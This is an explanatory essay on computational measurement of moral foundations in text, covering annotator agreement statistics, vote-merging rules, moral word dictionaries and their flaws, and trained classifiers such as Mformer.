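Suppose two annotators read 100 tweets for Purity. Both say yes to 2 tweets, both say no to 90, and they split on the other 8. Their agreement is high, at 0.92, mostly because they agree that Purity is absent from 90 tweets. They agree on only 2 of the 10 tweets in which at least one of them sees Purity.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is far lower. If the eight splits fall evenly, each annotator says yes to 6 tweets. Two people who said yes at random to 6 percent of tweets would agree in 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887 of cases. Kappa measures how far the annotators got from this level towards perfect agreement:

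kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

Kappa tends to be low when a label is rare. If the annotators had both said yes to 46 tweets and both said no to 46, still splitting on 8, the same agreement of 0.92 would have given a kappa of 0.84. Some researchers therefore also report the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which sets chance agreement at 0.5 however often the annotators say yes:

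PABAK = 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84

This adjustment overstates agreement on rare labels. Two people who each marked a random 6 percent of the tweets without reading them would get a PABAK of about 0.77 and a kappa of 0.

The next table gives some of the values that Hoover and colleagues report, with kappa first and PABAK second. They use Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

| Label | Black Lives Matter | 2016 election | Hate speech |
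|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.30 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.88 |
| Fairness | 0.53 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.94 |
| Loyalty | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.11 / 0.90 |
| Authority | 0.54 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.89 | −0.10 / 0.57 |
| Purity | 0.28 / 0.91 | 0.19 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.98 |

Hoover and colleagues conclude from the adjusted values that agreement is reasonably high. Trager and colleagues likewise report mostly low kappas but medium to high PABAK on Reddit. Concluding that agreement is high is too optimistic for rare labels. Purity in the hate-speech tweets has the best PABAK in the table because almost nobody marked it, and only 6 of 4,961 tweets got the label from at least half their annotators. Authority has a negative kappa in the same tweets, which means that annotators agreed less often than expected by chance. The PABAK values for Loyalty and Authority in Black Lives Matter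 are much more convincing because kappa is also fairly high.

Agreement between people also helps in judging a tool. If we treat one annotator's labels in the worked example as correct and the other's as the tool's output, precision and recall are both 2 out of 6, and F1 is 0.33. A classifier with an F1 of 0.50 for Purity would match its reference labels better than these two people match each other, even though its score looks poor.

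### Merging the labels

Most users want one answer per text. Hoover et al. and Trager et al. both give a text a label if at least half its annotators chose it. They call this a majority vote, but two annotators out of four are enough. Among the election tweets, most of which had four annotators, just over half of the moral labels come from such ties. A rule that required more than half the votes would remove these labels.

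A looser rule accepts any label that at least one annotator chose. The table compares the percentages of comments with each label under Trager and colleagues' rule with those that Chen and colleagues report for the same corpus. The first Fairness figure is the sum of Equality and Proportionality.

| Foundation | At least half the annotators | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 12.6 | 26.5 |
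| Fairness | about 14 | 29.5 |
| Loyalty | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Authority | 6.5 | 19.2 |
| Purity | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The second column is two to five times as high, which suggests a rule close to "at least one". The Twitter figures also suggest this. Purity makes up 9.3 percent of the individual votes there, so at most about 19 percent of tweets could have half their votes for purity, but Chen and colleagues count it in 22.3 percent.

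The looser rule keeps more examples of rare labels for training, but it also keeps every mistaken label, and these increase with the number of annotators. If each annotator wrongly marks a label 5 percent of the time, three annotators will produce at least one false label in 14 percent of texts, and five will do so in 23 percent. Most All Lives Matter tweets had three annotators and most Black Lives Matter tweets had five. Under this rule, Black Lives Matter would look more moralistic than All Lives Matter partly because more people labelled each tweet.

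The half-the-votes rule is safer for estimating how common a label is, though it can give odd results for a single text. Mokhberian and colleagues quote a tweet reporting that Freddie Gray needed spinal surgery after the police beat him, and that he died. Harm, Cheating, Betrayal and non-moral got two votes each, and Authority and Subversion got one each. The rule would give the tweet all four labels with two votes, including non-moral, if there were four annotators, but no label if there were five.

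*Beyond Human Judgment* uses a Dawid–Skene model instead of counting votes equally. The model treats the true label as unknown and estimates it together with each annotator's error rates. An annotator who often marks Purity when nobody else does then has less influence on the Purity labels. The result is a probability, so close calls remain visible. The method works well if the unusual annotator is careless, but if that person is the only religious conservative in the group, the model may discount the one reader who recognises a religious appeal.

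### Whether the annotators' politics matter

Ten of the 13 Twitter annotators called themselves liberal to some degree, one moderate, one slightly conservative and one conservative. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for Care and 3.55 for Fairness, but only 1.96 for Authority, 1.86 for Loyalty and 1.46 for Purity. The Reddit annotators also leaned liberal, and their families were richer than the average American family.

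People who care little about Purity may well be slow to notice it, or quick to see it in any mention of church. Hoover and colleagues suspect that ideology affects how annotators label political texts, and they released their annotators' questionnaire data so that others could investigate. But their corpus can hardly settle the question, because any comparison between liberals and conservatives would include only two conservatives.

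The news project provides better evidence. It recruited annotators to match the US population in politics and gender. The group still leaned slightly left, but a check for the effect of this imbalance found no significant difference in the annotations. This suggests that a slight lean in a large crowd matters little, but it is much weaker evidence about a group of 13 in which ten are liberal.

*That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge "canceling", also gave its annotators the questionnaire. Their gender, age and type of stake in the issue had no significant relationship with their foundation scores. Recruiting a mix of ages and genders may therefore not produce a mix of moral outlooks, and measuring the outlooks directly seems better. However, the result does not show whether the annotators' values affected their labels.

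### Error or a different reading

Some disagreement is plainly error. Mokhberian and colleagues found the slogan "no justice, no peace" labelled as Degradation and as non-moral, and neither label fits. But they think the labels for a tweet celebrating the arrest of six officers over Gray's death depend on whether the annotator supports the police.

They tried two ways of removing what they call noise. The first is to drop whole texts with high entropy, a measure of how widely the votes are spread:

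entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is each label's share of all the votes for a text. Entropy is 0 if every annotator chose the same single label. The tweet about Gray's surgery scores 1.75 (with natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 1.79 for six labels. However, entropy can be above 0 even when annotators agree completely. If they all mark a text as both Harm and Cheating, the entropy is 0.69.

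The second way is to drop individual labels that look out of place. A Degradation label is suspect if the text's wording is much closer to that of texts labelled Authority than to that of texts labelled Degradation. Classifiers trained after this cleaning did better on all three corpora. Dropping high-entropy texts helped on Twitter, helped slightly on Reddit and did not help on news, where many passages have zero entropy only because a single person highlighted them.

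These gains are weaker evidence than they appear that the deleted labels were errors. Mokhberian and colleagues cleaned the data before dividing it into training and test sets, which also made the test easier. Removing the same amount of data at random brought no improvement, but random removal does not make the test easier. A classifier would also score better if the deleted labels were legitimate minority readings.

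Ren and colleagues assume the opposite, that an annotator's disagreements with the others follow a pattern. They trained a classifier to predict how a particular annotator would label a tweet. Without the annotator's identity as input, it reached an average F1 of 0.626. A version that learned only each person's general tendency to choose a virtue, a vice or neither reached 0.668. One that also learned how each person responded to different kinds of text reached 0.728, and for Purity the F1 rose from 0.563 to 0.729.

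Random slips can't be learned, so much of the disagreement must be systematic, but it is less clear whether it is moral. An annotator who labels every prayer as Purity is also predictable, and may simply have misread the manual. About two fifths of the improvement came from general tendencies, which could reflect how readily a person uses a label. Groups of annotators also worked on separate sets of tweets, so the model may be getting information about the topic from an annotator's identity.

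Each explanation is probably right for part of the data. Researchers can correct labels that the annotator would withdraw on a second look, and keep the individual votes where annotators stand by different readings. They can do neither if the published dataset contains only the merged labels.

### Marking reasons and demands

Two corpora from 2025 record more than the label, which makes disagreements between annotators easier to diagnose. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 tweets in Portuguese, English, Italian and Persian, about half of them hate speech. Annotators gave each moral tweet up to three of the ten labels, in order of importance, and highlighted the words that justified each one. If one annotator chooses Harm and another chooses Cheating for the same tweet, the highlights show whether they were reacting to different phrases or reading the same phrase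 differently.

The Portuguese tweets had two annotators and the other languages had one each, so nobody can calculate agreement for almost two thirds of the corpus. In Portuguese, kappa was above 0.60 for every label, far higher than in the Twitter corpus, but the two annotators had discussed their disagreements first, which raised the scores. Their highlights overlapped less. Of the words that either annotator highlighted, both highlighted 55 to 63 percent, depending on the label's rank. The ranking may also be unreliable, because Hoover and colleagues' annotators agreed poorly on the dominant foundation.

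*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) labels the writer's demands in 11,503 German passages from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor. A passage counts as a moralization only if it uses a moral value to support a demand. A politician who calls child poverty a disgrace and says the senate must answer for it is moralizing, but a report that researchers collected data on child poverty is not, even though both mention the same harm.

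Annotators label the value with one of six foundations (the usual five and Liberty), then mark the demand. If the demand is only implied, they write it out, so a complaint that women still earn less than men becomes "Women should be paid equally." They also mark who makes the demand, who should act on it, and who would gain or lose. These details partly answer dyadic morality's questions about blame and suffering, which a Fairness label alone does not address.

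The procedure is slow. Two annotators independently decided whether each passage was a moralization (kappa = 0.71), and an expert settled their disagreements. Six trained annotators divided up the moralizations for detailed labelling, and a second person reviewed each file. For the test set only, three experts rechecked the passages marked as neutral and found 278 more moralizations. Partly as a result, moralizations make up 45 percent of the test set, compared with 18 percent of the rest.

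Becker and colleagues also had five people judge the same 150 passages using the same instructions. Two student assistants with a few months' experience found moralizations in 23 and 24 percent of the passages. Three experts, who had worked on the project for at least a year, averaged 38 percent and agreed with one another more than the students did. Becker and colleagues think that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition, and that people learn to apply the broader one with practice. If so, the experts' labels follow the instructions more closely, but the students' may be closer to what an ordinary newspaper reader would notice.

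## Counting words with moral dictionaries

Trained readers can label tens of thousands of texts, but a program that counts words can score hundreds of millions. The GDELT Project's *A 3.5 Year 634 Million Article Historical Backfile*, for example, is a dataset of word-based foundation scores for news articles. Such a program needs only a moral dictionary and a rule for turning matches into a score. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that word counting was still the most popular automatic method and often researchers' default choice.

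### Choosing the words

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek made the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) for a study published in 2009. They picked words by hand from "thesauruses and conversations with colleagues" and used them to compare the sermons of Unitarian and Baptist churches. They wrote the dictionary for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports how often each category of words occurs in a text. Its entries are either whole words, such as "abandon", or stems, such as "venerat*", which matches "venerated", "venerating" and "veneration".

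Publications disagree about the size of this dictionary, mostly because some count entries and others count words. Araque, Gatti and Kalimeri (2019), in *MoralStrength*, count 158 whole words and 166 stems, or 324 entries, and Nguyen and colleagues count 325. An earlier team had replaced the stems with the words they match, producing a list of 591 words. Provalis Research's *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0* gives an average of about 32 words per foundation, which fits the entry counts only if each of the ten poles counts as a foundation.

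Jeremy Frimer, Haidt, Graham and others later made a larger version, MFD 2.0. They started with typical words for each foundation and used a word embedding to find more. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. The team looked up the words whose vectors were closest to those of the typical words and chose by hand which to keep. MFD 2.0 has 2,104 words, and its creators recommend it over the first version, according to quanteda's *data_dictionary_MFD* (2023).

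Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, objected to letting experts choose the words at all. If moral judgments are quick intuitions, they argued, a few researchers deliberating over isolated words may miss what strikes ordinary readers as moral. They took their words from the news passages that crowd workers had highlighted, each worker looking for one assigned foundation per article. Every word has five weights, one for each foundation:

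weight = times workers highlighted the word for the foundation / times workers looking for that foundation saw the word

"Suffer" has a weight of 0.32 for Care, which means workers looking for Care highlighted it in about a third of the places where they saw it. Hopp and colleagues kept a word if it appeared in at least five highlights for some foundation and if workers looking for each foundation had seen it at least ten times. This reduced 15,953 different words to 3,270. Ten sightings is a low minimum, because a word highlighted in 5 of 10 places has the same weight as one highlighted in 500 of 1,000, although the first estimate is far less reliable.

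Workers highlighted whole passages, so a word can get a high weight because of the words around it. "Pocket", for example, is near the top of the list for Care, between "tortured" and "cruel". The articles also date from November 2016 to January 2017, just after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. "Elect" is near the top for Authority, "rigged" for Fairness, and "swamp" for Purity, presumably because Trump had promised to "drain the swamp". A researcher who applies the eMFD to texts from another decade or country is therefore partly measuring how often they mention the concerns of that winter.

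Araque and colleagues started from the original dictionary but wanted to record how strongly each word expresses a foundation. They used WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, to find the words that matched each stem. Then they removed unrelated matches by hand, since "caste*" also matches "caster sugar" and "church*" matches "Churchill". At least five crowd workers rated each remaining word from 1 (the negative pole) to 9 (the positive pole). The resulting dictionary, MoralStrength, has about 1,000 words.

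Workers agreed fairly well on the ratings for Care but poorly on those for Fairness. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement, Care reached 0.65. Fairness reached 0.17, then 0.34 after Araque and colleagues discarded five workers whose answers were inconsistent. The names given to the ends of the Fairness scale may help explain the low agreement. PyPI's *Moral Foundations Theory predictor and lexicon*, the documentation for the MoralStrength software, describes the raw ratings as running from "Proportionality" at 1 to "Fairness" at 9. If the workers saw those names, they had to treat rewarding people by merit as the opposite of fairness, which many people would refuse to do.

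### From matches to a score

With the original dictionary and MFD 2.0, a text's score for a foundation is the share of its words that belong to that foundation:

score = hits / words in the text

The eMFD and MoralStrength use an average over the matched words only:

eMFD score = sum of the matched words' weights for the foundation / number of matched words

MoralStrength score = sum of the ratings on the foundation's scale / number of words rated on that scale

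The tweet about America's "Parenting Problem" has 20 words, not counting the hashtag. The clearest candidates for Authority are "obey", which is in the original dictionary, and "law". Counting both gives a score of 2/20 = 0.10, and counting only "obey" gives 0.05, so one word can halve or double the score of a short text. The score also depends on how the program divides the text. If it splits "don't" in two, separates the hashtag from its symbol and counts the full stops, the tweet has 26 units and the same two words give 2/26 = 0.077. MFD 2.0 uses the same arithmetic with a longer word list.

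For the eMFD, suppose "obey" has an Authority weight of 0.20 and "law" has 0.30. If nothing else matches, the tweet's Authority score is 0.25. If "kids", "teach" and "problem" also match, each with a weight of 0.10, the score falls to (0.20 + 0.30 + 3 × 0.10)/5 = 0.16, even though the demand for obedience is unchanged. The tweet will probably score above zero for the other four foundations as well, because each matched word has a weight for all five. An eMFD score can therefore show that one article leans more towards Authority than another, but a score above zero does not mean that Authority is present.

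If MoralStrength rated "obey" 8 and "law" 7 (invented ratings), the tweet would score 7.5 for Authority, where 5 is neutral. A text with no rated word gets no score. Averaging can also produce odd results when a word has ratings on several scales, as two examples from its documentation on PyPI show. "My dog is very loyal to me" scores 8.875 for Loyalty and 5.125 for Authority. A sentence about a cat that isn't loyal but understands the owner's authority scores 6.9625 for Authority. "Loyal" evidently has an almost neutral Authority rating of 5.125, and "authority" must have 8.8, since the two average 6.9625. Mentioning loyalty therefore gives the second sentence a lower Authority score than the word "authority" would on its own.

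| | Original MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | MoralStrength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | Experts | Experts, then embedding neighbours | Highlighted news passages | Original MFD, expanded |
| Size | About 325 entries, or 591 words | 2,104 words | 3,270 words | About 1,000 words |
| Value of a matched word | 1 | 1 | Five weights from 0 to 1 | Rating from 1 to 9 |
| Divide by | All words | All words | Matched words | Rated words |

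### Short texts and long ones

Long texts contain more dictionary words because they contain more words. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on 6,800 posts about family from r/AmItheAsshole. The correlation between a post's length and its number of matches was 0.59 for the original dictionary, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. The eMFD's correlation is so high because it matches a nearly constant share of the words in any post, which suggests that many of its words are ordinary vocabulary.

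Some studies label a text with a foundation if it contains any word from that foundation's list. This makes long texts much more likely to be labelled. If one word in a hundred is an Authority word and the words occur independently, a 20-word tweet has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and a 140-word post has a 76 percent chance. Nguyen and colleagues describe a real post of about 140 words by someone who has stopped answering calls from a sister addicted to meth. Its only Authority word in MFD 2.0 is "refuses", which refers to the sister refusing help. The post would still be labelled with Authority, though few readers would say it is about respect for authority.

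Dividing the number of hits by text length removes most of the correlation between the two but makes the scores of short texts erratic. Two hits give a score of 0.10 in a 20-word tweet and 0.014 in a 140-word post. Each hit adds 0.05 to the tweet's score, so a list of the "most moral" texts will consist largely of very short ones that happen to contain a hit. A long post may also make its moral point in one sentence and tell a story in the rest, which lowers its score.

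The eMFD's rule avoids dividing by length, but a short text's score may still depend on one or two words. A tweet whose only dictionary word is "suffer" gets 0.32 for Care whether it is about a famine or a football team. Hopp and colleagues also advise caution with headlines and tweets because a short message may contain no dictionary words.

### How little the dictionaries have in common

These dictionaries share fewer words than one would expect, given that they are all supposed to measure the same five foundations. MFD 2.0 was meant to improve on the original dictionary, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it contains only 281 of the original's words, or 47.5 percent. Of the words in the eMFD, 89.5 percent are in neither of the other two.

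Scores from the eMFD and MFD 2.0 correlate only weakly to moderately. Hopp and colleagues compared them on 1,985 news articles that they had kept out of the highlighting task. The eMFD's Care score correlated at 0.62 with MFD 2.0's count of Harm words, but at only 0.24 with its count of Care words. The eMFD's Loyalty score correlated at 0.29 with the count of Loyalty words and 0.16 with the count of Betrayal words. Switching dictionaries therefore noticeably changes what a researcher measures, especially for Loyalty. Wang and Inbar note that in political texts even the link between ideology and moral language has depended on the dictionary.

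Some word choices also build in stereotypes. MFD 2.0 lists "mother" under Care and "father" under Authority. Among the posts about family, those that mentioned a mother scored higher for Care under MFD 2.0, and those that mentioned a father scored higher for Authority, partly because those words themselves count as hits. A study that used MFD 2.0 to examine how people describe their parents would therefore associate mothers with care and fathers with authority from the mention of the parent alone. The classifier Mformer showed no significant difference between the two groups of posts.

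*Morality Codebook*, a set of instructions for judging moral keywords in context, instead counts references to a specific mother or father as Authority. This is less sexist, but it would label a lyric about missing one's mother as Authority.

### What the validation tests measured

The dictionaries' creators did test them, but mostly on easier tasks than matching the label a reader would give a text. For MFD 2.0, more than 1,000 people from 58 countries wrote essays of about 100 words, each on one of the ten poles. Provalis Research reports that the new lists separated these essays better on average than the old ones, as measured by how densely each pole's words occurred in essays on that pole compared with essays on others. This shows that the words suit explicit discussion of a foundation. But a letter to a newspaper about a footballer on strike may not contain the word "loyal", which people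 asked to write about loyalty will probably use.

In one of several tests of the eMFD, Hopp and colleagues found that its Care score correlated at 0.36 with whether an article was about killing and at 0.28 with whether it was about wounding. For the older dictionaries, the two correlations were about equal. Hopp and colleagues count this difference as an advantage of the eMFD, but it isn't clear that it is, since both topics involve harm and the older dictionaries did slightly better on killing and much better on wounding. The topic labels also came from a system that relies heavily on keywords, so the test partly compares one word list with another.

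Hopp and colleagues also used each dictionary's scores to predict how often people shared an article on Facebook. The eMFD explained 2.9 percent of the variation, compared with 0.8 percent for the original dictionary and 0.7 percent for MFD 2.0. This is roughly a fourfold improvement, as they say, but it leaves 97 percent unexplained. Sharing is also an indirect test of the dictionaries, because people share articles for many reasons besides their moral content.

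A more direct test is to predict labels that people have given to texts. Araque and colleagues did this for tweets about Hurricane Sandy, using simple models that each had different information. With only the original dictionary's counts, the average F1 was 0.602. Counting MoralStrength's words, and using their ratings to assign each word to a pole, raised it only to 0.605. A model that could use every word in the tweets reached 0.799. These figures are useful only for comparison, because Araque and colleagues artificially increased the number of rare examples. The comparison still counts against the dictionary, which lacks most of the words that reveal a moral concern in tweets about a hurricane.

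Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that every dictionary ranked labelled texts less accurately than a trained classifier, although each new dictionary tended to improve on the one before.

### Words out of context

Many dictionary words also have meanings unrelated to morality. The original dictionary includes "constant" and "balance" under Fairness and "joint" under Loyalty, so a physics lesson can score for Fairness and a complaint about a sore joint can score for Loyalty. MFD 2.0 includes "bully", usually a noun or verb but also an old-fashioned adjective meaning "excellent". A program that identifies parts of speech could exclude the adjective, but it couldn't distinguish a joint statement from a joint of beef as easily as a reader could.

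Topic words cause larger errors than odd meanings because they occur so often. MFD 2.0 lists "pandemic" as a Purity word, which may have seemed harmless when the list was compiled, since the theory's account of disgust includes disease and contamination. In texts from 2020, however, the dictionary would count ordinary mentions of the news as concern about Purity. MFD 2.0 also lists "police" as an Authority word, so a tweet that says America has a police problem gets the same score for that word as a tweet that denies it.

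Names are another source of false matches. *Morality Codebook* instructs annotators to consider whether a keyword is part of a proper noun. Such keywords often have no moral meaning, but annotators can decide that they do. The codebook's example is a lyric that mentions the song title "Cleaning Out My Closet", where "cleaning" still suggests Purity. A counting program has to include all such names or exclude them all.

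A dictionary that lists whole words misses any inflected forms it leaves out. MFD 2.0 contains "desecrate", "desecrates", "desecrated" and "desecrating", but it contains "deify" without "deified". Lemmatizing the text, which means reducing each word to its basic form, solves this problem. Stems match more forms without lemmatizing, but they also match unrelated words, as when "church*" matches "Churchill".

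Negation is harder because the relevant word may be some distance away. The cat that is "not loyal" in PyPI's example gets 8.875 for Loyalty, the same as the loyal dog. Another example, a complaint that something is not fair because a girl cheated on her exams, gets 9.0 for Fairness, the highest possible rating. These errors matter most when researchers score the poles separately. When researchers only want to know which foundations a text concerns, "loyal" and "fair" still identify the right ones in these examples.

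Hopp and colleagues' software can recover some of the context by parsing sentences into subject, verb and object. In "The United States condemned North Korea for further missile tests", it identifies the United States as the actor and North Korea as the target. In the news articles they studied, the moral words most often attached to Trump as the actor were "promised", "vowed", "threatened" and "pledged". This can help identify whom a text blames, but they present it as a demonstration and didn't measure how often the software gets the roles right.

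### Comparing meanings instead of matching words

Embedding similarity avoids the need for an exact match. A researcher picks a few seed words for each foundation, looks up their vectors and averages them. For Authority, Nguyen and colleagues used "authority", "obey", "respect", "tradition", "subversion", "disobey", "disrespect" and "chaos". The researcher then averages the vectors of all the words in the text and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction:

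similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the average vector for the seed words and b is the average vector for the text. The product a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Nguyen and colleagues used vectors of 200 numbers from a model trained on 27 billion words and symbols from Twitter.

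Hopp and colleagues recommend embedding methods for short messages because a tweet about "following the rules" can resemble Authority without containing a seed word. But the version Nguyen and colleagues tested did worse than any of the three dictionaries in their comparison. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.59 across the five foundations, only slightly better than guessing, and it also came last on tweets alone.

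Averaging probably explains much of this. In the parenting tweet, "obey" and "law" supply only two of the 20 vectors, and each counts no more than words like "we", "have" and "a". The average therefore reflects little of the one sentence that matters. Nguyen and colleagues add that a method based on the average of a few seed words can capture only a limited amount, and that choosing good seeds is still difficult. The method did equal Mformer's AUC of 0.75 on the Loyalty vignettes, and versions that give common words less weight might do better.

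### Dictionaries in other languages

Translating a moral dictionary takes more than looking up each entry, because an English word may have several translations with different moral connotations, and stems rarely carry over. "Obey" has four forms in English, but the Portuguese *obedecer* has dozens, so a Portuguese dictionary needs either its own stems or a reliable lemmatizer. Researchers who made a Chinese version of the original dictionary both translated and revised the word list.

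A version in another language also needs its own test. For a Japanese dictionary, researchers could ask Japanese speakers to describe situations in which people follow or violate each foundation, then check whether the dictionary assigns each description to the right foundation. As with the essays for MFD 2.0, participants would know which foundation they were writing about, which weakens the test. It would still show whether the dictionary contains words that Japanese speakers use for these concerns, which translation alone can't establish.

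*A Moral Foundations Dictionary for European Portuguese* (2023) lists three shortcomings that Araque and colleagues had also found in the English original: the dictionary has too few words, some of them are rare in everyday language, and the entries don't record how strongly a word expresses a foundation. Translation can't fix the first two and may make them worse. Araque and colleagues cite "apostasy" and "homologous" as rarely used English words, and their Portuguese translations are unlikely to be common.

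A translated list also keeps the moral categories of the English original. A Persian version of any of these dictionaries would have no category for *qeirat*, the concern with guarding one's relatives and nation, unless its makers added one. This is feasible, and Araque and colleagues have made a separate dictionary for Liberty. But the makers would first have to ask local readers which words they associate with the concern, then check the list on texts that weren't written for the purpose. Comparing raw scores between languages is riskier still, because a higher Purity score in Portuguese than in English may only mean that the words on the Portuguese list are more common.

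### When counting is good enough

Counting is the right method when the question is about words. A historian who wants to know when politicians stopped saying "duty" needs a count of that word, and a classifier's Authority labels would only be a distraction. Counts are also easy to audit and repeat, because anyone with the same list and texts can get the same number years later and see exactly which words produced it.

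For questions about moral concerns, counting is most defensible when comparing large collections of long texts of the same kind, such as one newspaper's editorials over several decades. Errors that occur at the same rate throughout cancel out, so false Fairness hits from "constant" and "balance" don't create a trend if they are as frequent in 1990 as in 2020. The errors don't cancel when the topic changes along with the date, as it did in 2020, or when a researcher compares different kinds of text, such as sermons and tweets.

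Researchers can check whether a result depends on a few words by listing the words that contribute most to it. Suppose Purity rises from 2 to 6 hits per 1,000 words, and "pandemic" accounts for 4 of the 6. Without that word there is no rise. Graham, Haidt and Nosek used a similar check in their 2009 study of sermons. They identified the words that contributed most to the differences between churches, then read them in context to confirm that their uses fitted the foundation. Many later users of the dictionary have counted words without reading them in context.

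On the website of his book The Righteous Mind, Haidt reports how often Democrats and Republicans used the central words of each foundation. He calls the result a "crude measure" and says the next step would be to look at the words in context. Contrary to his predictions, Democrats used two of the central Loyalty words slightly more than Republicans did.

Reading a sample takes little time compared with the full study. A researcher could draw 50 random uses of each of the ten most influential words and record how many express the foundation. If only 10 of the 50 uses of "order" concern Authority and the rest are about restaurants and parcels, the researcher should drop the word. Reading 200 texts with no hits would show what the dictionary misses. It is also worth repeating the analysis with a second dictionary. Because the lists overlap so little, a result that appears with both is less likely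 to depend on a few odd entries.

Even a carefully checked dictionary score does not measure the share of texts that express a moral foundation. An average Care score of 0.02 means that 2 percent of the words are on the Care list, which could come from a few texts full of such words or from many texts with one each. A dictionary is also unsuitable for deciding whether a particular tweet expresses Care. A researcher who needs to estimate that share or classify individual texts should label some texts by hand and train a model on them.

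## Training a classifier on labelled texts

Training a classifier does not require choosing a list of words. Mformer, which Nguyen and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the best documented of these classifiers. Newer ones beat it on most tests, but it is still a good example of how they work.

### From a text to a probability

A classifier takes numbers as input, so the first step is to encode the text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Mformer does this with RoBERTa, an improved version of the language model BERT. Zangari and colleagues explain that models of this type take in the words on both sides of each word at once. "Order" therefore gets different vectors in "law and order" and "order a pizza", whereas a dictionary counts both as the same word. RoBERTa also puts a marker at the start of every text. After 12 layers of processing, the marker's vector of 768 numbers serves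 as a summary of the whole text.

A small output network then reduces the 768 numbers to two, a for the foundation's presence and b for its absence, and converts them into a probability:

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With a = 1 and b = 0, the probability is about 0.73. The output is meaningless at first because this network starts with random weights. During training, the program compares each predicted probability p with the human label and computes a penalty, which is −log p if the text has the label and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. For a tweet labelled Authority, a prediction of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 and a prediction of 0.10 gives 2.30. The program then adjusts all the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more texts. Nguyen and colleagues tried two to six passes through the data and kept the setting that worked best on texts they had set aside.

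The Mformer team used 87,135 examples (34,987 tweets, 34,262 news sentences and 17,886 Reddit comments) and held back a tenth for the final test. They gave a text a label if at least one annotator had chosen it, arguing that annotators are more likely to miss a foundation than to see one that isn't there. A Mformer score of 0.7 for Care therefore means an estimated 70% chance that at least one annotator would mark the text as Care.

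Mformer consists of five models, one per foundation. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a single model with five outputs, but the separate models' AUC was 12 to 24 percent higher. Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) also got much weaker results from a joint model in *MoralBERT*, and they attribute this to overlap between moral categories. Separate models may not always be better, though. Judging by the percentages, Nguyen and colleagues' joint model did worse than a simple logistic regression on every foundation, which suggests a problem with its training. News sentences also lack labels for any foundation that nobody was assigned to look for, and a separate model for that foundation can leave those sentences out.

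### What the training adds

The table gives the AUC of each method on the held-out texts. The logistic regression is the best of several versions that Nguyen and colleagues tried. It uses RoBERTa-based text vectors but leaves the language model unchanged.

| Foundation | Original MFD | MFD 2.0 | eMFD | Embedding similarity | Logistic regression | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
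| Fairness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Loyalty | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Authority | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement over the dictionaries comes from learning word weights rather than from using context. Another logistic regression, which used only weighted word counts and not word order, reached 0.75 for Authority, 0.11 above the best dictionary. Mformer adds a further 0.10. For Loyalty, the word-count model gains 0.16 over the best dictionary, and Mformer adds only 0.07. A researcher with labelled texts but no suitable hardware could therefore get a useful classifier from a very simple model.

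Mformer does best on tweets, with an AUC of up to 0.91, and worst on news sentences, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that errors in the news labels contribute to the lower scores. A sentence is labelled Care if any part of it falls inside a passage that a crowd worker highlighted for Care, so a highlight that runs three words into the next sentence may mislabel that sentence.

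News is also hard to label because reporters avoid explicit moral language. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in *MOKA* that articles convey values through the events they report, and that these values are much harder for language models to detect. *EMONA* (2024), a dataset of 400 news articles with moral labels on 9,613 of about 45,000 events, also notes that the judgments can be very implicit. A sentence saying that a minister cancelled a visit may imply betrayal only in light of the previous paragraph, which Mformer cannot use because it processes one sentence at a time.

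### Unfamiliar topics

A classifier tested on a random tenth of the same corpora has a fairly easy task, because the held-out tweets concern the same protests and elections as the training tweets. Researchers, however, usually want to score texts on new topics. Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, tested BERT across the seven topics of the Twitter corpus. BERT could transfer what it had learned to a new topic, but further training on that topic made it worse at the old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. On a poster about the study, the team adds that forgetting occurs even when the new training set is small. They also report that in most of the classifier's errors, at least one annotator agreed with the classifier, so some of the errors reflect disagreement among annotators.

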